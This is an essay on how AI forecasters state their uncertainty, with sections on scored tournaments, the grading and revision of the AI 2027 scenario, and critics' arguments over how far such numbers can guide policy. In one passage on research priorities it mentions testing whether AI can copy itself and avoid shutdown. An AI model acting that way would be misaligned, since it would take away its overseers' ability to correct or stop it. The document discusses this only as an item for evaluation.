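Part of the dispute, though, was about whether to trust chains. The worried group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps of logic, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help predict the future. A chain can't locate this disagreement, because someone who distrusts the whole method may give a probability for every step without revealing why she disagrees.

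One commenter on the results thought that people who expect a break with history have to rely on theory, since sceptics can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another replied that this explains why the worried group uses long arguments but doesn't make those arguments more reliable. A third noticed that the worried group began its own summary by claiming that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics left this claim out when they summarised the group's views. On that account, it is the sceptics' position that depends on a long chain of steps.

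Finding a disagreement also doesn't settle it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had four months for discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

### Deciding what to investigate

Froolow used ranges to pick out the step of a chain most worth studying, and a forecaster can compare planned tests in a similar way. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks a test has a 25% chance of finding a dangerous ability. That finding would raise her estimate to 35%, while a clean result would lower it to 15%, so the test would move her estimate by an average of 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 5 = 7.5 percentage points. She can calculate this figure for each test and fund the one that moves her estimate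 most relative to its cost.

Admitting uncertainty about an estimate helps a decision-maker if research can change the estimate before she has to act. An adversarial collaboration between groups with different estimates looked for questions whose answers could do this, and nearly all of them would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating a typical pair with one person from each group.

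Very low estimates make this result hard to avoid. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and thinks a test has a 10% chance of finding something alarming. Even if all the risk lies in worlds where the test finds something alarming, the finding can raise her estimate only to 0.12 / 0.10 = 1.2%. If she expected it to raise her estimate to 10%, her present estimate would have to be at least 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the more general point that if one question were expected to greatly reduce the disagreement, the two groups would already disagree less.

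The main objection to the argument from decisions is therefore that a wide range may be impossible to narrow in time. Still, the exercise showed that some popular topics, including AI's near-term economic effects, weren't strong tests of either group's position. It also showed that each group would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds, which suggests that the participants' estimates depended partly on whom they trusted.

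### What could show an admission wrong

Forecasters admit uncertainty in several ways, and some of them expose the forecaster to much more risk of error than others.

| Admission | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Range inside a model | Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time | Over many such ranges, far more or fewer than 80% contain the true value |
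| Sensitivity test | Their trial of RE-Bench ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 | A plausible value that they didn't try changes the answer |
| Adjustable inputs | The AI Futures Model's website | Nothing, although the default settings can be wrong |
| Verbal disclaimer | Carlsmith's request that readers hold his numbers lightly | Nothing, unless he also says how far off they might be |

A forecaster can make any one range safe by making it enormous, but some scores also penalise width. A common penalty for 80% intervals is the width of the interval plus ten times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. If AI reaches a milestone in 2030, an interval of 2027 to 2050 gets a penalty of 23 points and one of 2028 to 2035 gets 7. If AI reaches it in 2040, the wide interval still gets 23, but the narrow one gets 7 + 50 = 57.

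Critics can test a sensitivity analysis immediately, as the physicist did with the RE-Bench ceilings. Adjustable inputs instead let readers see what their own assumptions imply. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that visitors to the AI Futures Model's website can choose which of the model's three methods sets the date of the automated coder. But if the site can produce almost any date, the model earns no credit for including the right one, so only the results from the authors' chosen settings count as a forecast.

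Verbal disclaimers are the hardest to test, but an author can make them testable. Muehlhauser wrote in the main text of his insomnia report that his list of about 70 systematic reviews was fairly complete. In a footnote, he said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five that met certain conditions, and a reader could check this by counting the ones he missed.

A disclaimer can also identify the right problem without changing the forecast. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted Alexander's observation that Cotra had been least certain about algorithmic progress, where she made her largest error. A careful reader could have used her warning to widen the forecast, but it didn't help anyone who used only her probabilities. The next question is whether readers reward such warnings, which critics say carry no risk for the author.

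### How audiences respond

In five experiments published in *PNAS* in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a source less. The 5,780 participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty, given as a numerical range or a phrase. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

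In 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons published 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, of how people respond to advice about uncertain events. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice allowed for uncertainty. In 2023, Gaertig and Simmons reported 12 more studies, with 17,615 participants, on subjects including sports results and deaths from Covid-19. In all but one, people were at least slightly more likely to follow an adviser's best guess if it came with a confidence interval.

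These experiments suggest that AI forecasters have little to lose from publishing ranges and may gain some credibility. They measured whether people trust such advice, not whether it is trustworthy. A forecaster who made up her interval might gain as much trust as one who spent months on it, especially if the true answer won't be known for decades, whereas sports fans can check a prediction within days.

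### How scored forecasts have fared

Some AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament run by Karger and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that have since resolved. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, which correspond to Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%.

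A single surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, since faster AI progress would affect all of them. The forecasters also weren't cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

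As a group, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. Anyone who adds steps to a chained model should want to know whether those steps improve on extending the trend.

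Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with participants' views on existential risk, so neither the worried group's record nor the mathematics result shows whether that group's long-run fears of catastrophe are right.

A one-year survey gave a more favourable picture of AI forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the results for 2025 with the median answers of 421 people, mostly followers of AI Digest, which ran the survey. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

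| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans calling computers or technological change the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

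The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, with errors in both directions. The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Revenue also grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple. People who expected very capable machines before 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of four risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 = 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The fourth median forecast, 40% for persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI removed that category from its framework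 in April 2025. With so few questions, that one result could have changed whether the forecasts did better than guessing, since the average would have been 0.233 if the persuasion rating had stayed the same and 0.283 if it had risen.

Ten questions aren't enough to judge a forecaster's calibration either. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten independent events. There is a 15% chance that five or fewer happen, which would make her look overconfident, and a 15% chance that nine or more happen, which would make her look underconfident. If one cause affects all ten events, the results are even weaker evidence of her calibration.

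The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert on its panel expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That is probably right, but a commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, and the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two.

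The panel answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the horizon doubled every four months from April, it would exceed six hours by the end of December.

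The experts' short-run misses are also a reason to suspect that the panel's AGI date is too late, but they don't show by how much. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a median date of 2050. Multiplying these gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the overall median is some years later than the 2050 in the headline. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts could be wrong about programming benchmarks but right that such broad competence will take much longer.

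### Grading a scenario

AI Futures Project has publicly checked the many dated predictions in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) assigns a pace to each quantitative prediction, where 100% means that events are on schedule, and finds an overall pace of about 65%. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this transition would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

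The 65% depends on how the authors average. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative about the pace of AI than the other categories, so they averaged within each category before averaging across categories. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They also had to decide whether to grade the time-horizon forecast from their model or the one readers saw on their published graph, which contained an error. Horizons had grown at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph.

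AI Futures Project said in reply to a comment that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Progress on this measure therefore looks very slow, partly because the original estimate was too high.

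*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put actual progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Reality may have caught up somewhat, but the list of predictions had also changed. The update leaves out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. One of the omitted benchmark predictions was among the scenario's clearest misses. It forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached 74.5%. The update lists the prediction about public concern over AI as the biggest error. It also says that the Chinese government did not seem to have consolidated the country's AI projects, which the scenario had expected by mid-2026.

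None of this measures calibration, because the scenario doesn't give a probability for each prediction. Its pace was also faster than some of its authors expected. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would delay that to early 2028, still well before Lifland's own April 2025 median of 2030. Events can therefore move more slowly than the scenario but faster than Lifland forecast. The scenario's detail made it possible to grade, but also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Lifland told AXRP that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific possibilities is valuable even when each one is unlikely.

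Its qualitative predictions did better, and most were on pace. Some were easy to meet: its authors admit that a passage describing how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. Other predictions can't be graded yet. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that predictions about benchmark scores and revenue can be checked against numbers, but nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The difficulty of alignment is one of the steps on which Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed most, and the forecasting record so far provides almost no evidence about it.

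## How critics answer the admission of uncertainty

No one can yet check the hardest steps in these forecasts against events, so people argue about how much credit forecasters deserve for admitting what they don't know. Much of the argument has been about AI 2027, because it reached so many people. Its team reported almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks.

### Whether candour repairs a weak model

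Titotal, the physicist who found the faults in the AI 2027 timelines code, accepts rough models as an exercise. But Titotal objects that the forecasters presented one as rigorous research, attached it to a short story and promoted it on podcasts, and that some readers then made life decisions because of it. Titotal doesn't think the wide ranges excuse this, and considers even those ranges far too narrow. If an equation is wrong, the range it produces is a poor guide to when AI will arrive. Titotal recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and declined to offer a rival forecast because it would probably be shaky too.

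Lifland and Kokotajlo offered Titotal $500 for pointing out mistakes. Lifland argued that theirs was the least bad timelines model, and that publishing it was better than keeping it private because readers could see where the dates came from and other people could improve on it. He said on AXRP that another reader, Peter Johnson, had led him to problems in the model before Titotal did.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Lifland moved his median for AGI, here meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He cited corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. The effect of the corrections supports his case for publishing, but it also means that the first readers saw a model with mistakes large enough to affect his forecast.

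One commenter was dissatisfied with the "least bad" defence because the best available forecast can still be too poor to use. The commenter suspected that the authors had adjusted the model's many free inputs until its dates matched their intuitions. Thoughtful people's intuitions are evidence, but of a different kind from a measured trend, and a simulation that only reproduces them adds nothing.

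Lifland agreed that having so many free inputs was a reason to distrust the model, and that he had probably tuned some of them unintentionally. But he said the modelling had also changed the authors' minds, and their past forecasts partly support this. In December 2024, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2035 to 2032, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. Two months later, Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, though he suspected that recent events had already prepared him to accept it. The model moved their forecasts in opposite directions, so it wasn't just a copy of what they both believed.

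Another commenter saw the model as a check that the scenario didn't contradict known trends, not as the source of its dates. That fairly describes how the model seems to have been used, but the check is weak. Titotal's six curves showed that someone with enough free choices can make very different futures fit the same data.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, objected that Titotal was judging the forecast by the standards of physics. He argued that nobody can model AI progress to that standard, but people still have to decide what to study and where to work, and the realistic alternatives are a made-up number or no number at all. He agreed that nearly every input should have had a range and that most AI forecasters are too confident, but pointed out that wider ranges would make both very fast and very slow progress more likely.

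One of Zvi's readers replied that the uncertainty isn't symmetrical. The scenario has superhuman AI arriving in 2027, so it could arrive at most two years earlier, but it could arrive decades later. Any waiting time is lopsided in this way, but a wider range around the same median still makes a very early date more likely, as Zvi said.

A writer on AI governance admired Titotal's technical work but disputed the advice about robust plans. The writer argued that staying in one's present job is also a bet on when AI will arrive, and that most people are doing nothing about AI. Someone who saves less for a few years or delays having children because of AI 2027 can recover if AI comes late. In policy work, there may be no plan that suits every date. A person who expects AGI within a few years might try to influence the current government, while one who expects it in 30 years would do better to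 build expertise first, and splitting their effort between the two may mean doing both badly.

Suppose a plan for early AI is worth 10 if AI comes early and 2 if it comes late, and the reverse is true of a plan for late AI. A compromise worth 5 either way is never the best choice on average, because whatever the chance of early AI, one of the other two plans is worth at least 6 on average. A compromise worth 7 is the best choice whenever the chance of early AI is between 37.5% and 62.5%. Titotal's advice is therefore good when there is a good compromise. Otherwise, people need at least a rough idea of whether early or late AI is more likely, even if every forecast is poor.

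Zvi's argument establishes that people have to use some estimate, but not that they need a complicated forecast. A simple extension of METR's trend would provide an estimate. AI 2027 would have to show that its extra equations improve on it, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament even the median of many forecasts showed no sign of beating simple trends. Zvi himself would have left most of the detailed gaps out of the final calculation and used them only to guide his intuition.

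The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in 2025 that the critique vindicated his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". Zvi found this absurd, since Titotal had just reviewed the model publicly and in great detail, and the authors had responded. A reader answered that journals have good reason to review work before publication. Most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it before anyone had reviewed the code. Journals can also require authors to commit to their methods in advance and declare conflicts of interest.

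Both have a point. Titotal's review was probably more thorough than many that journals commission, but it appeared in June, two months after the AI 2027 scenario. Titotal had planned to ignore the scenario and took an interest only because it kept spreading. When reviewers choose forecasts because they are popular, their corrections will usually come after most of the audience has moved on.

### Caveats that readers miss

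The front page of the AI 2027 website warned that the scenario was a best guess, and compared writing it to predicting the course of a third world war, but with less precedent. However, the timelines forecast page didn't say prominently that many of its inputs were judgements, not measurements. Lifland also acknowledged that Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, and others had sometimes cited the length of the supporting research as a reason to take it seriously, which readers could give too much weight.

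He gave several reasons for not adding a clear disclaimer. He may have assumed it was obvious that any AGI forecast relies on intuition. He also thought that showing three forecasters' very different curves at the top of the page made the point. And he worried that a disclaimer would lead people outside his community to dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning, and that he had been frustrated with earlier forecasters for the same omission.

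The commenter who had raised the problem replied that leaving the disclaimer out was risky for persuasion too, because a critic could then expose the omission. The same commenter had said that the forecast at least made good propaganda. Another commenter objected that people with real reasons for a belief shouldn't need to mislead anyone into sharing it, but added that this wasn't an accusation of lying.

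One forum user thought that practically every time authors make up some numbers and add a dozen caveats, readers ignore the caveats and accuse them of claiming to be rigorous. He considered AI 2027 a perfect example. Another user answered that what readers ignore depends on how authors present it. The title "AI 2027–2047" would have made the uncertainty harder to overlook, but even that would have understated it, because the 10th and 90th percentiles are more than 100 years apart in both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for superintelligence.

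Lifland told AXRP that the name AI 2027 had contributed to a focus on the year that the team hadn't anticipated. Some readers were annoyed that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He was still fairly pleased with the result, since many people came to think that AGI could arrive soon, which was roughly what the team wanted to tell them. The team wrote two endings because they worried that readers would overestimate their confidence in a single one. The endings show uncertainty about whether humanity survives, but they don't show any about the date, since both follow the same timetable up to late 2027.

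Titotal's critique had the word "bad" in its title, which Zvi thought lowered people's opinion of the forecast without informing them. Neel Nanda, defending Titotal, replied that many people read only the title, so it has to convey the main message. If Nanda is right, a scenario with a single year in its name also needs a title that conveys its main message.

A warning that the inputs were uncertain wouldn't have fixed every problem with the presentation, because the authors had publicised a graph that didn't match their model. On the graph, which was labelled as their projection, each doubling of the time horizon took 15% less time than the last. Their model used 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 30 months at 15% and after 45 months at 10%.

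Lifland's worry about scaring readers away is more plausible for a vague disclaimer than for a range. The experiments on advice suggest that he could have put his 80% interval in the headline with little downside. The defenders are right that some readers will ignore any caveat. That is a good reply to critics who blame the authors for every careless reading, but a poor one when the authors could easily have predicted the misreading and addressed it with a few words in the title. AI Futures Project has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

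### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, object to governments acting on forecasts of AI catastrophe, and better presentation wouldn't change that. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom should be able to justify the limits to those people. If it bans the open release of AI models because of a forecast, the companies and researchers harmed by the ban are entitled to know how the forecast was made.

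Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible answers. One is to point to similar past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it compares a customer with, which is good enough for setting prices. People have compared extinction caused by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any of these comparisons helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

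A forecaster can instead calculate the risk from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids, even though nobody has seen one cause a global catastrophe. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. They can then use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI forecasts that start from the brain's computation use much shakier assumptions, and they don't address loss of control.

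The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the middle half of superforecasters' estimates ran from nearly zero to 1%. Both groups had exchanged arguments for months, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought their written reasons were the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

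This criticism applies only partly to chained models, because forecasters can base some of the steps on measured trends. But nobody has data on how often people keep control of systems more capable than themselves. The criticism is therefore much stronger against Carlsmith's overall probability, which depends on the steps about control, than against a forecast of when the automated coder will arrive.

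Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful for policy if the milestone matters. On the forecasting website Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science.

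Narayanan and Kapoor also use forecasters' admission of uncertainty as an argument against them. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that forecasters have to allow for errors in the assessment itself, and that for unlikely disasters this allowance often matters more than anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reasonable, but they point out that no model can be used to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, or how large the risk is if so. A forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice therefore always ends up with a guess. That is correct, and it describes Lifland's adjustments to his own model well, but a forecaster who leaves out the allowance is also guessing, because they assume the model is right.

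Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent forecasting record doesn't justify trusting a guess about a rare risk, because people can't tell from a record who exaggerates such risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

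Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck accounts for most of the difference between their scores. If they predicted the same events, most of that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough with either score. The two disagree only on events with a true chance below 1%, which make up about 1,000 of those forecasts. A simpler check needs about 300. If someone correctly gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, the probability that none of them happens is only 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

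Exaggerated risk estimates can be detected, but nobody can find several hundred independent events that resemble extinction caused by AI. Without them, a good record at predicting elections or benchmark scores is weak evidence that an estimate of the probability of such an extinction is accurate. The critics' argument about track records depends more on this lack of similar cases than on the arithmetic of scoring.

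They suspect that scoring also pushes estimates upwards. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. Their footnote gives the more accurate rule, which is to report the mean. For someone equally torn between 0.01% and 1%, the mean is about 0.5%. That is half the high estimate and 50 times the low one, but it isn't inflated. As with Froolow's simulation, the mean is the right figure for a decision about a single event.

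Probability estimates can mislead officials even when forecasters report them honestly. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

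Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk, and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader agreed that the forecasts were unreliable but replied that if the risk is so hard to estimate, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why they didn't require policies to help if the risk turns out to be high.

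They come closest to an answer in a footnote to their essay, where they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom and so ask only those people to justify their estimates. Their conclusion depends more on this principle than on anything they say about forecasting. Someone who accepts the principle can reject restrictions even if the best available estimate is fairly high, while someone who doesn't will want to use that estimate, however poor.

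Under this principle, a government accepts only measures that would have benefits even if the risk were zero, so it can refuse measures that are worth the money. It would never insure a building against fire, for example. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion. It is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is above 2%. The government should therefore pay at 3%, the chance that the tournament's median AI expert gave to extinction, but not at 0.38%, the median superforecaster's figure. Under the principle, it would refuse in both cases.

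Another reader raised a problem that applies even to a perfectly accurate forecast. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and an overall probability doesn't measure that. For asteroids, scientists can estimate what would happen if nobody did anything. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them.

A chain is more helpful here than a single number. A policy that halved Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems would also halve his total, if the other conditional probabilities stayed the same. The forecaster still has to guess how large the policy's effect would be, but she can say which step it is meant to affect.

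### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

In 2023, Cowen made a broader argument from uncertainty. He wrote that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He called existential risk a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". He also thought that people grow gloomier the longer they argue about the future, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how it might survive. He was especially wary of arguments with many parts and newly invented concepts, a description that roughly fits Carlsmith's premises about APS systems. He advised going ahead with AI, as people had with fire.

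Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 33%, so he thought things would probably be fine, but he objected to using ignorance as the reason. He couldn't tell what the best version of Cowen's argument was, so he considered three possible versions.

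The first is that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so without strong evidence the risk from AI must be very low. Alexander replies that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, the lack of precedent would hardly be a reason to relax. The estimate also depends on which past cases one counts. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, which suggests a risk near 0%. But Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species of human ancestor replaced the one before it, and those suggest a risk near 100%.

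Another version gives extinction a 1% chance by counting it as one of a hundred possible futures, but those futures aren't equally likely. By the same method, anyone could make the starship seem safe by thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as uranium or religious converts.

The last version assumes that a danger has no chance of happening until somebody proves it is real. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when some experts said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

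Alexander is right about all three, but his own rule for ignorance has a similar flaw. He says that someone with no information about a claim should give it 50%, and his example is a made-up question about whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". Someone who knows nothing about AI could apply this rule to the claims that it will kill everyone, that it will make everyone rich, and that it will do neither. Only one can be true, but the three probabilities would add up to 150%. As with the 20-sided die, a person who knows nothing still has to decide how to divide up the possibilities before giving them probabilities. A forecaster who says 50% because she has no idea is therefore making a choice, just as Cowen is when he calls the risk distant.

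A better version of Cowen's case relies on the record of adopting new technologies. People who adopted fire and printing couldn't predict the results, and on the whole they were right to go ahead. If predictions about AI are no better than theirs would have been, that record may be a better guide than any forecast. The argument requires AI to resemble the earlier cases in how much damage it could do, though it doesn't require AI to be safe. Surviving past mistakes is little evidence that people will survive a different kind of mistake. Cowen and Alexander disagree mainly about that resemblance, and the unpredictability of the future doesn't support either side.

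The evidence so far counts against Cowen's claim that arguing makes people gloomier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the worried group became somewhat less worried and the sceptics hardly changed their views. Long arguments can also make people less gloomy, since the usual complaint about multiplying many steps is that it makes catastrophe look too unlikely.

Not knowing whether AI is dangerous justifies neither alarm nor reassurance. Astronomers who saw a starship would have good reason to worry because they would know that it was enormous and that somebody had built it. Similarly, someone who wants to slow AI down needs reasons to think it is dangerous, beyond the fact that nobody can rule out the danger.

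### When a forecaster changes the date

Critics can also cite a forecaster's revised date to challenge the original one. After AI Futures Project published its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 prediction had been delayed. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In January, AI Futures Project confirmed that its dates had moved later but said the coverage contained substantial errors.

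Some articles implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with a date from the new model that was closer to a median, which makes a delay look longer than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and the remaining 40% to later years. Her most likely year is 2027 and her median is in 2029. A reporter who compares the two will find a two-year delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

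The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also attributed the model's default results to Kokotajlo, although they came from Lifland's settings. The website identified them as Lifland's, but Kokotajlo is better known, and AI Futures Project later made his settings the default. The project also accepted some blame for the first mix-up, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently.

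A fair comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic each time. These are the two men's medians for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo's forecast did move later by around two and a half years, and Lifland's by around three and a half. Someone who mistakenly compared the old most likely year of 2027 with Lifland's 2035 would have found a delay of about eight years. In early 2026, Lifland told AXRP that he thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

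Forecasters should change their forecasts in response to news, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. A forecaster who expects to find AGI more likely next year should already find it more likely now. By this test, the earlier changes look worse than the recent delay. Lifland moved his median 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, in a series of steps in the same direction. In 2021 he had been deliberately cautious because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased towards early dates. Newspapers didn't treat the earlier changes as an embarrassment, although they were much larger than the delay.

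A forecast date normally moves somewhat later as time passes without the event. If a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2026 to 2035, her median is the end of 2030. After two years without AGI, her median moves to the end of 2031, even if she has learned nothing else. The AI 2027 authors' medians moved by years in nine months, and this effect can't explain much of that change.

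The critics' best argument is that most of the 2025 delay came from repairs to the model. Forecasters deserve credit for changing their minds when the facts change, but that defence doesn't cover a change made because an old equation was wrong. Such a change should make readers trust the equations less, including the new ones. It doesn't follow that AGI must be far away, since a faulty model isn't evidence for any particular date.

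In April 2026, the forecasters moved their dates earlier, mostly because of new evidence about AI. Anyone who counted the January delay against them would have to count this change in their favour, or explain why only delays matter. Supporters would likewise have to justify treating the delay as a sign of honesty and the earlier dates as proof that the forecast had been right all along.

Later revisions are also likely to combine new evidence about AI progress with corrections to the model. For *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August, the forecasters reassessed how fast AI was progressing and also changed the model to allow for the training that companies need before they can benefit from better software. A headline that gives only the old and new dates doesn't show how much of the change came from each. In December 2025, AI Futures Project estimated how many years of the change came from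 each correction. Readers need that breakdown to tell whether AI has slowed down or the forecasters have fixed a mistake.
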